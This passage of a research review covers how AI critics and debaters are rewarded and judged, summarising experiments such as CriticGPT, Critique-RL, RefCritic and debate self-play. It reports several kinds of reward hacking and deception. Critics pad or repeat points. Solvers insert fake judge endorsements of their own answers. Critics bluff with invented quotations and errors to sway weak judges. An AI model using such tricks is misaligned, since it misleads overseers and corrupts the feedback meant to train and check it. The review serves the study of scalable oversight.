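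Suppose a critique with two comments has a predicted rating of 1.0, and one with five comments has a predicted rating of 0.7. With a bonus of 0.05 per comment, the shorter critique scores higher, at 1.10 to 0.95. With a bonus of 0.2 per comment, the longer one scores higher, at 1.7 to 1.4. Across the settings that McAleese and colleagues tried, the average number of quoted passages ranged from two to five.

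The sponsor can therefore choose between more real findings and fewer false ones without retraining the critic. But nobody knows which setting would improve the target model most. To find out, McAleese and colleagues would have had to train a separate target model with critiques from each setting, which they considered too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data and a better model, but acknowledged that critics might instead introduce new biases.

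### People working with CriticGPT

Some contractors began their review with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They usually kept or deleted each comment, and less often reworded one or added their own. These teams of contractor and CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. Their rate of invented problems and nitpicks was between that of contractors alone and that of CriticGPT alone. At a given level of comprehensiveness, the teams made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone did at any setting of the search, mainly because people filtered its output.

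CriticGPT also found problems in answers that people had approved. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison slightly overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and some reviewers may have been persuaded by a false claim. Even without adjusting for this, about three-quarters of the flagged answers didn't receive a substantially lower rating.

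Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference when contractors judged solutions to hard programming-contest problems. The contractors saw one correct and one incorrect solution to a problem and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. McAleese and colleagues had generated many solutions to each problem to find suitable pairs, but only one critique of each solution. They suspect that this gave the critic too little computation to find the bugs.

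### Rewarding agreement with a human critique

A critic can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, especially if there are only two possible verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read two answers, criticise both and pick the better one. The usual training reward depends only on the pick, so a model that guesses at random gets the reward half the time.

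Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique for 26% of its correct picks, and a smaller model trained specially for this task did so for 44%. In one example, a model correctly preferred one of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, but it praised that answer's structure and called both answers factually correct. The human critic had preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

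Wang and colleagues added a reward for making the same points as a human critic. Their first version used recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. If the human made three points, a model that makes four points and matches two of the human's has a recall of 67%. A model that makes 20 points and matches all three has a recall of 100%, even though the other 17 match nothing in the human critique. The model learned to write too many criticisms, and its reward rose while its scores on separate tests fell.

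They then switched to F1, which balances precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model with four points now scores 57%, while the one with 20 scores only 26%. This change removed the incentive to pad a critique with new points, but in longer training runs the model began repeating the same points. Repetition can increase the reward. Wang and colleagues gave the full critique reward if F1 was above 50% and nothing otherwise. Suppose the human makes two points, and the model makes one of them plus one unrelated point. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 50%, so it gets no reward. If it repeats the matching point, and the grader counts both copies, two of its three points match. Precision rises to 67% and F1 to 57%, so the model gets the full reward.

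The critique reward rose, responses became extremely long, and the model's picks became less accurate. Wang and colleagues then told the grader, another language model, to check first for repeated arguments. This blocks the exploit they had seen, though a model that reworded the same argument each time might still get past the check.

Testing the measures before training would not have revealed the problem with recall. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, the version of recall that counted all the human's points was the most accurate measure tried, agreeing with 94% of the labels when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the grading. The equivalent version of F1 agreed with 86%. But the models that wrote those critiques had not been trained to exploit either measure. A sponsor choosing a payment rule has to test it on critics that have already learned to earn the payment.

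The critique reward improved the final model, which was right on an average of 63.4% of comparisons across seven tests, against 61.6% with the same training but no critique reward. (Wang and colleagues report 64.8%, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%.) Part of the improvement came from withholding the critique reward whenever the pick was wrong, since the average without that rule was 62.8%. The critiques also became more useful. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used them to revise programs, 87.2% of the programs passed a set of coding tests, compared with 82.3% when it used critiques from a model rewarded only for its picks.

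### Rewarding a better revised answer

If the purpose of criticism is to improve answers, it seems natural to reward the critic for the improvement. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried this on mathematics problems with known answers. The critic read a solution, declared it right or wrong, and gave advice. The target model, which training left unchanged, then revised its solution. They tried three rewards based on whether the original and revised answers were right:

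| Original answer | Revised answer | Reward for a right revision | Reward for the change | Reward weighted towards corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The critic became too conservative when it was rewarded either for a correct revision or for the change in correctness between the original answer and the revision. It stopped spoiling correct answers but got little better at fixing wrong ones. These two rewards are bound to have similar effects, because they differ only by whether the original answer was correct, which the critic can't influence. When the reward was weighted towards corrections, the critic became too aggressive. It fixed more wrong answers but kept leading the target to abandon correct ones.

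A critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones would learn the same habits. Suppose that challenging an answer leads the target to fix half of its wrong answers and spoil half of its right ones. If the critic earns 1 for any right revision, a challenge raises its expected reward only when the answer is more likely wrong than right. The target got about 66% of these problems right before any criticism, so the critic does best to leave most answers alone. When the reward is weighted towards corrections, the critic loses only 0.2 for spoiling a right answer, so a challenge raises its expected reward whenever the answer has more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong.

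Xi and colleagues measured the critic's verdicts directly and found that none of the rewards trained it to judge both right and wrong answers well. As its verdicts on one kind improved, its verdicts on the other got worse. To fix this, they train the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, whatever happens to the revision. In the second, it earns 1 for a right revision plus a smaller reward for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic.

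The table gives results on MATH, a set of competition problems, with both the critic and the target starting as Qwen2.5-3B. The supervised critic learned by imitating example critiques. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards the critic based only on the revised answer.

| Critic | Correct verdicts | Right answers after revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9% |
| Supervised | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| CTRL | 69.3% | 46.1% |
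| Stage one only | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% |

The critic trained only in stage one judged answers much better than CTRL's critic but did not lead to more correct answers, so judging an answer and helping to fix it are partly separate skills. When Xi and colleagues included a reward for correct verdicts in stage two, the three improvement rewards they tried gave similar results, between 47.7% and 48.6%.

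With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the two-stage critic raised the target's accuracy from 45.7% to 58.4%. Training the target to correct itself, with no separate critic, achieved 56.5%, about two percentage points less. The separate critic can also criticise other models without training them further.

The critic's judgement carried over less well to unfamiliar questions. Xi and colleagues tested the 7B two-stage critic on TheoremQA, which covers subjects such as physics and finance, with a different target model that got 21.6% of the questions right before revision. The critic's verdicts were correct 51% of the time, about twice as often as a supervised critic's, but a critic that called every answer wrong would have been correct 78% of the time. After revision, the target got 30.4% right with the two-stage critic and 29.8% with the supervised one, so the large difference in verdict accuracy hardly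 affected the answers.

### RefCritic's double reward

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) also combined a reward for the verdict with one for the revision. The critic earns 1 for a correct verdict. If the original answer was wrong and the critic said so, the target tries eight revisions, and the critic also earns the share of them that are right. Five right revisions out of eight would bring its total to 1.625. A correct revision after a mistaken verdict earns the critic nothing.

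The rule still gives the critic a slight reason to reject answers when it is unsure. If half the revisions that follow a correct rejection succeed, the critic earns more reward on average by rejecting any answer with more than a 40% chance of being wrong. This bias is much weaker than in Xi and colleagues' experiment, where the threshold was one in six.

Before using rewards, Tang and colleagues trained a critic to imitate about 10,000 critiques from a stronger model, keeping only those with correct verdicts. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, this raised the critic's share of correct verdicts from 52% to 81%. But the target model, Qwen2.5-14B, answered 14.4% of the problems correctly without a critic and only 15.0% after revision. Many of the critiques reached a correct verdict through poor reasoning, or located the error without explaining how to fix it.

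They then trained the critic with the verdict reward alone for 600 steps, which brought the target to 18.5%. Adding the revision reward for another 300 steps brought it to 21.2%. In a comparison run that continued with the verdict reward alone, the target reached 19.6%, so the revision reward accounted for 1.6 of the 2.7 points gained in the last phase. With a stronger target, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, adding the revision reward gained 1.2 points on the 2025 problems but lost 0.7 on the 2024 ones. Most of the benefit in these experiments came from rewarding correct verdicts.

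RefCritic's critics also got better at locating errors, although neither reward depended on where the error was. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a critic can find the first wrong step in a solution, the critic based on DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.1, up from 68.8 before training. The scores combine accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, so a critic can't do well by finding fault with everything. The critiques grew much longer during training, but in this case they also got better.

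### Later reward rules

Several newer methods assign a separate penalty when criticism damages a correct answer. *ReCrit* (2026), which trains models on scientific questions, gives its largest reward when criticism leads from a wrong answer to a right one, and its largest penalty when it leads from right to wrong. The model gets a smaller reward for keeping a right answer and only a small penalty for staying wrong, because a heavy penalty would encourage it to change its answers blindly.

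*ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic for a model that detects sarcasm in pictures with text. The critic's advice earns a reward only if it improves the model's answer, and advice that changes nothing earns zero, which discourages generic comments. The critic also gives each answer a score *s*, which earns *s* − 1 if the answer was right and 1 − *s* if it was wrong. This formula favours extreme scores. A critic that thinks an answer is 60% likely to be wrong earns the most on average by giving the lowest possible score. Under a rule based on the Brier score, it would earn the most by reporting its actual uncertainty.

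Rewarding only a model's answers doesn't seem to make it a good critic. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), one model solves a problem and criticises each of its own steps. After training with rewards for only the final answer and the format, it was about as good at detecting wrong steps as before. Adding a reward for the critiques raised its detection rate from 31.6% to 57.3%. GPT-5-mini labelled the steps, so these figures measure agreement with another model.

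### Training critics without an answer key

In the mathematics experiments, the critic's reward depends on an answer key, so the critic can't earn it by fooling a judge with a persuasive but false criticism. Without a key, the reward usually has to depend on someone's opinion. Having to persuade a judge may also slow learning, even when an answer key determines which verdict earns the reward. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for correct verdicts, it learned to recognise wrong solutions, but when they rewarded it for convincing a model judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly.

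The simplest substitute for a key is to ask a model whether a critique is sound, but results on a small sample, Wang and colleagues' 49 labelled critiques, suggest that this can work poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73% of the time when it judged the critiques directly, and 92% when it compared their main points with a human critique. GPT-5-mini's agreement rose from 49% to 86% with the same change.

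Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the critique reward where no human critique existed. This predictor became steadily less accurate as the critic's writing changed if it was trained once and then frozen, but it stayed accurate if they kept updating it with new examples. The critic trained with the updated predictor did about as well as one trained with human critiques throughout. The method therefore needs fewer human critiques, but it still needs some, and Wang and colleagues warn that it may not work on fully open-ended tasks.

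Developers can create an answer key where none exists by planting errors, and a program can sometimes plant them more cheaply than contractors can. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes a small critic that detects when a model has misquoted a figure from a table. One version learned from examples in which simple rules had inserted four types of error, so the developers relied less on larger models for labels. The method suits misquoted figures because they are easy to fake convincingly. Realistic flaws in a business plan or a legal argument would be much harder to plant.

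For mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) adds a "meta-verification" step that checks the problems the critic alleges. The developers credit this step with largely reducing invented problems. They also labeled new proofs automatically by running many checks on them, then used the labels to improve the critic without further human annotation. If the critic and its checker make the same error, it could pass into the training data.

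Xi and colleagues tested their two-stage method on news summaries, where there is no single right answer. A reward model trained to predict people's preferences replaced the answer key. The critic learned to predict the reward model's scores to within about 1 point on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.8 points before training, and the revised summaries also scored higher. But the same reward model provided both the training reward and the final scores. The experiment shows that the critic learned what that model scores highly, and a critic that had learned to exploit the model's weaknesses could have produced the same result.

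## Experiments that train a model against a paid critic

In 2026, Google DeepMind found that training a solver together with its critic can stop the solver from learning to fool a weak judge. The solver also became slightly more accurate than one trained without a critic. But the critic learned to bluff, and the researchers had to limit how much it could write. Other experiments gave conflicting results on how badly a bluffing critic misleads the judge and whether the critic needs training at all. All of these experiments measured accuracy on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, and none tested whether the solver's answers to related questions were consistent with one another.

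In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training models by having them debate copies of themselves. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early attempt, used questions about short stories. The judge could see only the parts of each story that the debaters quoted. The debaters argued for assigned answers, so the experiment could show whether the judge chose answers more accurately, but not whether the debaters' own answers improved. In the newer experiments, the solver writes its own answer.

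### One model in two roles

Kenton and colleagues used a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both solver and critic, on problems similar to those in mathematics competitions. The model could reason privately before writing in either role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. It could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

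The judge cast eight votes on whether the solver's final answer was right, and each vote gave 0.125 to either the solver or the critic. To train the critic, the researchers generated several critiques of one solution and had the judge vote on each. To train the solver, they generated several solutions to one problem, each followed by a single critique. A solution scored well if the judge still voted that its answer was right after the same model had criticized it.

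The experiment compared training the solver with a judge and a paid critic to two other methods. One used the same judge without a critic. The other replaced the judge with a program that compared each final answer with the known one, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

### What the critic changed

With the critic, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%. It peaked at 72.6% without a critic and at 77.3% with the known answers. Kenton and colleagues express the gain as a share of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers:

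(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

This percentage is less certain than the gain because the 77.3% comes from a single training run. The lower end of its 95% interval is 75.9%, and if that were the true ceiling, the critic would have closed about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that the critic helped, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

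A gain of two percentage points is small. The critic's effect after the peak matters more, because a developer without known answers to check against can't see when accuracy peaks and is likely to train past that point. Accuracy fell as training continued without a critic, but stayed close to its highest level when there was one.

Kenton and colleagues also measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge who is always right and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient declined steadily without a critic and remained stable for much longer with one. It can show a decline that the percentage of correct verdicts understates. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 70 of the right ones and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones is correct 85% of the time and has a coefficient of 0.58. If the solver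 learns to fool the judge, so that the judge accepts all the right solutions and 23 of the wrong ones, the judge is still correct 77% of the time, but the coefficient falls to 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver's main trick was to add comments in which it pretended to be the judge or an opponent and approved of its own work. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

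One problem concerned a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile while the boss keeps adding new ones. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and the eighth has been typed by lunch. The task was to count the possible orders in which the remaining letters could be typed after lunch. The solver answered 128, which would be correct if letter 9 always went to the top of the pile before any other letter was typed after lunch. It then wrote that its opponent could find no flaws and that the judge would find the logic clean, and it several times mentioned being rewarded. The judge accepted the answer, but the correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might have been typed before lunch or might arrive when the secretary is partway through the pile.

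Tricks like this seem to be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the solver trained without a critic began fooling the judge sooner. Skill at getting the judge's approval also carried over to new problems better than skill at solving them. The researchers suggest this is because a weakness in the judge tends to be the same on every question, whereas a mathematical method helps with only some.

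### How the critic behaved

Some of the critic's objections were accurate and useful. In one case, the solver had found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a certain sum could fall to about 3.62. The critic pointed out that no positive numbers produce that sum. The judge checked this, agreed, and rejected the answer.

In another case the critic called a correct solution contradictory because the solution treated a zero first term separately. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection. The critic often conceded that a solution was right early in training, but rarely did so late in training. It mostly pointed to steps that the solver had skipped or not justified, which the judge found convincing. It also complained about the wording of problems, for example that a question didn't say whether the numbers had to be real. These complaints sometimes won a few votes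 but seldom a majority.

The critic did this even though, in most runs, its prompt said that its first duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions. Another prompt told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution, but after training the critic behaved the same way with either prompt. The payment explains why. If the judge would give all eight votes to a correct solution, a critic that confirms it earns nothing, while one that wins a single vote with a quibble earns 0.125.

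*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses a different rule, under which the critic loses if it disputes a solution that the judge accepts. Both sides can win if the solution is right and the critic agrees. This removes the reward for a quibble that only partly persuades the judge. However, the judge still decides who was right, so the critic might gain by persuading it to reject a correct solution. The experiment didn't train the debaters, so it doesn't show whether they would learn to exploit the rule. Kenton and colleagues briefly tried allowing draws, and the results were no better than having no critic.

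Kenton and colleagues also found that training can override bad instructions. When they told the solver to give a convincing but wrong answer, it did so at first, and once wrote in its solution that it was supposed to be wrong. By the end of training it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. They call this a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a habit learned in earlier training. Training did not correct a critic told to mislead a weakened version of the judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout, and kept doing so because the judge kept believing it.

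Kenton and colleagues deliberately accept some dishonesty from the critic. They use only the solver's first answer in deployment, and compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever the facts. On this view, a false objection does no harm if it leads the solver to write better solutions. But a sponsor who wants to act on the criticism, or show it to users, could not rely on a critic trained this way. The deployed solver is also the same network that learned, as the critic, to argue for false objections. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of this training on deception to future work.

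### Word limits and rebuttals

In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge tended to favour, and soon won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy collapsed, probably because a judge that rejects everything gives right and wrong solutions the same score, so the solver can't learn from it.

Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits kept training stable and led to similar peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used more bold type and sometimes dominated the exchange, but the solver's accuracy did not fall.

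A 150-word limit that stops the critic from overwhelming the judge may also stop it from exposing a subtle mistake, because some errors take longer to explain, especially to a judge who is weaker than the critic. These results don't measure that effect. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models leads players to fool the judge by default unless something restrains them, and they would like to find a less restrictive method.

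They also tried giving the solver a chance to reply. This made no difference with the standard judge, because it was already performing well. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge could rarely solve a problem itself and had to rely on what the debaters wrote.

The critic adapted by making more brazen false claims. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed the solver had misread the question, and wrote in capitals. Its valid objections were mostly about copying errors. The critic easily swayed the weakened judge, although the judge still did better with this critic than with none.

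Adding a rebuttal improved the judge's verdicts further. The solver's accuracy nearly matched what the standard judge and a critic had achieved without a rebuttal. In one exchange, the critic vaguely urged the judge to examine a derivative, the solver replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge ruled for the solver, whose answer was right. But the solver also learned to use capitals and to accuse the critic in its rebuttals. The extra turn requires generating another piece of text for every debate, and it gives the solver, as well as the critic, a reason to exaggerate.

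Training with a critic is slower even without rebuttals. Only about half of each batch trains the solver, and Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. The critic seemed to stop improving after roughly the first quarter of training, and the solver after about 40% of it.

### Why telling the truth was hard to learn

The critic stopped improving early. In separate tests by Kenton and colleagues, it could learn to recognise wrong solutions when known answers decided its reward, so its main difficulty was convincing the judge of the correct verdict, which it learned slowly.

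They did not establish the cause but suggest that the judge may be too stubborn or too inconsistent. If the judge votes the same way whatever the critique says, training can't distinguish good critiques from bad ones. An inconsistent judge also makes them hard to distinguish. If it is equally likely to vote either way, the solver's share of eight votes will typically vary by about 18 percentage points by chance. A critique that shifts the judge's voting probability by 5 points would then often score worse than one that has no effect, and it would take many comparisons to tell which is better.

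The critic's task was also harder than in an ordinary debate, where it only has to attack. Here it had to defend right answers as well as refute wrong ones. The judge ruled only on the final answer, and a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A critic that finds a mistake therefore can't assume the answer is wrong, and may have to solve the whole problem itself. The judge faces the same difficulty. This removes part of the advantage that debate theory relies on, which is that checking one disputed step is much easier than finding the answer.

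### A critic that taught the judge to say no

A concurrent experiment by Wells et al. (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, had a similar design but a worse outcome for the judge. The solver and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems were the harder ones in the MATH competition set. The solver became more accurate during training and did better than one trained with the same judge and no critic, but the judge became less reliable because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

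The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, often without naming a real error. In a longer version with a rebuttal, it agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A judge as strong as the debaters also came to reject more correct solutions, but the change was slower.

The solver probably improved while its judge got worse because training reinforces solutions that score better than other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic then cuts these figures to 35% and 5%. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but they are still 30 percentage points more likely to be accepted than wrong ones, so training still favors them. This training signal disappears only if the critic wins nearly every time, as it did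 in the DeepMind trials without a word limit.

The solver's own tricks do more direct harm. When the judge accepts a wrong solution because it contains a fake endorsement, training reinforces both the endorsement and the wrong answer. A sponsor who wants only the solver's answers can therefore tolerate a judge who is too strict more easily than one who is too lenient. The critic's bluffing would matter much more if the sponsor wanted to use the critic's reports.

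### Does the critic need training?

The research group Arcadia Alignment tested the value of an optimised critic in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). The group generated many attempts and selected those the judge scored highest, instead of training models. Selection can substitute for training because both favour whatever the judge rewards, and it takes less compute.

For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. These roughly 52,500 texts cost around $500. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was right. Suppose that without critiques it gives a wrong solution 0.9 and a right one 0.8. The highest-scoring solution is then the wrong one, but if critiques lower the scores to 0.3 and 0.6, it is the right one. To imitate a trained critic, the researchers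 gave more weight to the critiques that lowered each solution's score most.

The main experiment used 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong but could sometimes solve: programming problems, formal proofs in the language Lean, and visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 test. With no critic, stronger selection made the chosen programs less accurate even as the judge's scores rose, but it raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. Adding an ordinary critic reduced judge hacking on programs and proofs. Optimising the critic made no measurable difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks.

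A rebuttal helped on the programs and the puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs. To test whether the debates helped merely by using more text, the researchers let the solver think for as long as a full debate would take. Debate still did better on the programs and puzzles, but not on the proofs.

The programming results suggest that a stronger critic might matter when it is better at finding specific inputs on which a program fails. Critiques that gave such an input worked best. On about half of the ten programming problems, stronger critics were better at finding these inputs and accuracy rose, but on at least one problem even the best critic couldn't find one, and optimising that critic did harm.

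One of the successful critiques contains a mistake. The program was supposed to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The critic considered a centre with two neighbours and argued that the program's formula gives 6 when the answer is 4. The formula is wrong, but the answer is 5, because the first move reaches one neighbour and getting from there to the other takes four more moves on average. The judge didn't notice the critic's mistake, and the judge's confidence in the program fell to zero, compared with 59% after a weaker critique.

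One of the researchers found in a follow-up analysis that extra critiques did help when the judge's scores were averaged over all of them. Picking out the most damaging critique added little, except on programs when there was also a rebuttal. With selection this light, a sponsor might gain more from several ordinary critics than from one paid to be as harsh as possible.

This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary tests that a critic left untrained was no better than none. But selection can only choose among solutions the model already writes, while training can build a habit over thousands of problems. A solver in training might learn to get past a fixed critic, and then use the same method everywhere. Arcadia's researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect this, and that a stronger critic may become useful only once the solver has begun to exploit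 the ordinary one. Their sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells et al. | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unpublished problems similar to AIME | Harder MATH problems | Programs, proofs and puzzles |
| Solver's starting skill | Slightly below the judge's 67% | Close to the maximum, then restricted | Usually wrong on the chosen questions |
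| Method | Training both roles | Training both roles | Selection, no training |
| Limit on the critic | 50 to 150 visible words | 768 tokens (over 500 words) | One to three paragraphs |
| Solver's accuracy | Rose, then held | Rose | Usually rose with a critic |
| Main problem | Bluffing, mostly contained | Judge rejected correct answers | Optimised critic added nothing measurable |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the models started with different levels of skill. Before training, Qwen3-30B-A3B could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognise correct solutions to them. They think this is why Wells et al. limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Much of what the solver learned may have been how to work within that limit. Gemini had more mathematics left to learn, both as the solver and as the critic.

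The length of the critiques could also explain the difference, since the DeepMind critic overwhelmed its judge too when it could write freely. Having the last word is less likely to explain it alone, because the critic also spoke last in the main DeepMind experiment without overwhelming the judge. Results were worse with a weaker judge in both training experiments, but even the stronger judge in the Wells experiment became too strict.

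Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied how a model in training discovers a judge's weaknesses. They trained a small solver, Qwen2.5-1.5B, without a critic, against judges that sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they estimated how often the solver would produce each trick and how often the judge would accept it, and multiplied the two. If the solver writes 256 answers at each step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and works 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5% and works 90% of the time earns about one, so the solver should learn the first trick sooner.

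In all 12 of the main runs in which the solver exploited the judge, it began with the trick with the highest product. The trick with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the solver's earlier training because it almost never produced them on its own, so the experiment is better evidence of which trick comes first than of how often judge hacking occurs.

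A developer could apply the same test to a critic before training it, by counting how often it makes each kind of false objection and how often the judge believes it. Long, emphatic critiques would probably be both frequent and often believed. A critic could also make the judge less likely to accept a given trick from the solver.

Lyu and colleagues found that the solver exploited the judge only on hard problems. The training method rewards a successful answer more strongly when the other attempts at the same problem fail, and on a hard problem a trick may be the only answer that succeeds. Similarly, when the solution is correct, a critic can win only with a false critique. A critic that attacks only real errors can win at most 5% of debates if 95% of solutions are right, but up to 35% if 65% are right. This may be why critics bluffed so heavily on the easier MATH problems, but none of these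 experiments varied the share of correct solutions alone.

Designing rewards to fit a theory may not be enough to prevent such failures. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models in prover-estimator debate, on long reasoning tasks whose answers a program could check. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully designed the rewards to fit the theory's assumptions.

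## Experiments on whether criticism helps the judge

Criticism makes a judge's rulings more accurate when the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks what the critic says. Otherwise, it usually makes no difference, and it sometimes leads judges to abandon correct opinions. Most reward-for-criticism schemes pay critics based on a judge's ruling, so these conditions affect how often the sponsor pays for real errors. The critics in the experiments below weren't trained to win, so they probably bluffed less than critics trained against a judge.

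*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the relevant passage, so some of the benefit may have come from the evidence they supplied rather than the errors they exposed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters could. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone. This weaker result is more relevant to paid criticism, because someone checking a chatbot's program or proof can usually see all of it.

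### Two conditions for a useful critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal tried to find out why criticism helps the judge in some cases and not in others. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require the solver to infer a rule from examples and produce an exact grid. A model proposed an answer, and the same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and judged whether the answer was right. The baseline, called open consultancy, used the same proposer but no critic.

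The judges' score was macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If 75% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer is correct 75% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.43 because its F1 for wrong answers is zero.

The table shows the five pairings of models. An objection counts towards the critic's precision if the answer was wrong, whether or not the critic gave the right reason. The last column gives the share of correct rulings in which the judge did its own checking, first for consultancy and then for debate.

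| Proposer and critic, then judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Critic's precision | Critic's recall | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 85% | 73% | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 97% | 78% | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 92% | 49% | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 83% | 47% | 82%, 31% |
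| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 63% | 67%, 53% |

Only the first three of the five gains are statistically significant. The gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points.

In the three pairings that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The smaller Qwen3.5 judge had a macro-F1 of 0.66 when it saw only the answer. Its critic's verdicts scored about 0.86, and the judge reached 0.85 after reading the critic's first statement. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic in the last pairing was less than a point better, so those judges could gain almost nothing by following the critic.

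A critic doesn't have to be very good in absolute terms to help the judge. Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120B each caught only about half of the wrong answers, but without a critic, Opus 4.5 got 37% of its rulings wrong, compared with 17% for gpt-oss-20B. Being better at checking answers than at producing them isn't enough to guarantee a gain, since this was true of the models in all five pairings, including the two that gained nothing.

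The judge also has to check whether an objection is correct. In one problem, a program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. When the Qwen judge saw only the program, it mostly reran the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the program allowed sums that no tree can have, since the sum for a three-node tree is at least 5. The judge then made up its own test, with three nodes and a sum of 3, and found that the program failed it.

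The gpt-oss judge responded differently to a similar objection. For an input of 0, the program should have printed 1 but printed 4. The critic identified that input, although it wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge drew up a table of test cases in which the program printed 1 for that input because of a special rule, which the program didn't actually have. It then accepted the program with 99% confidence.

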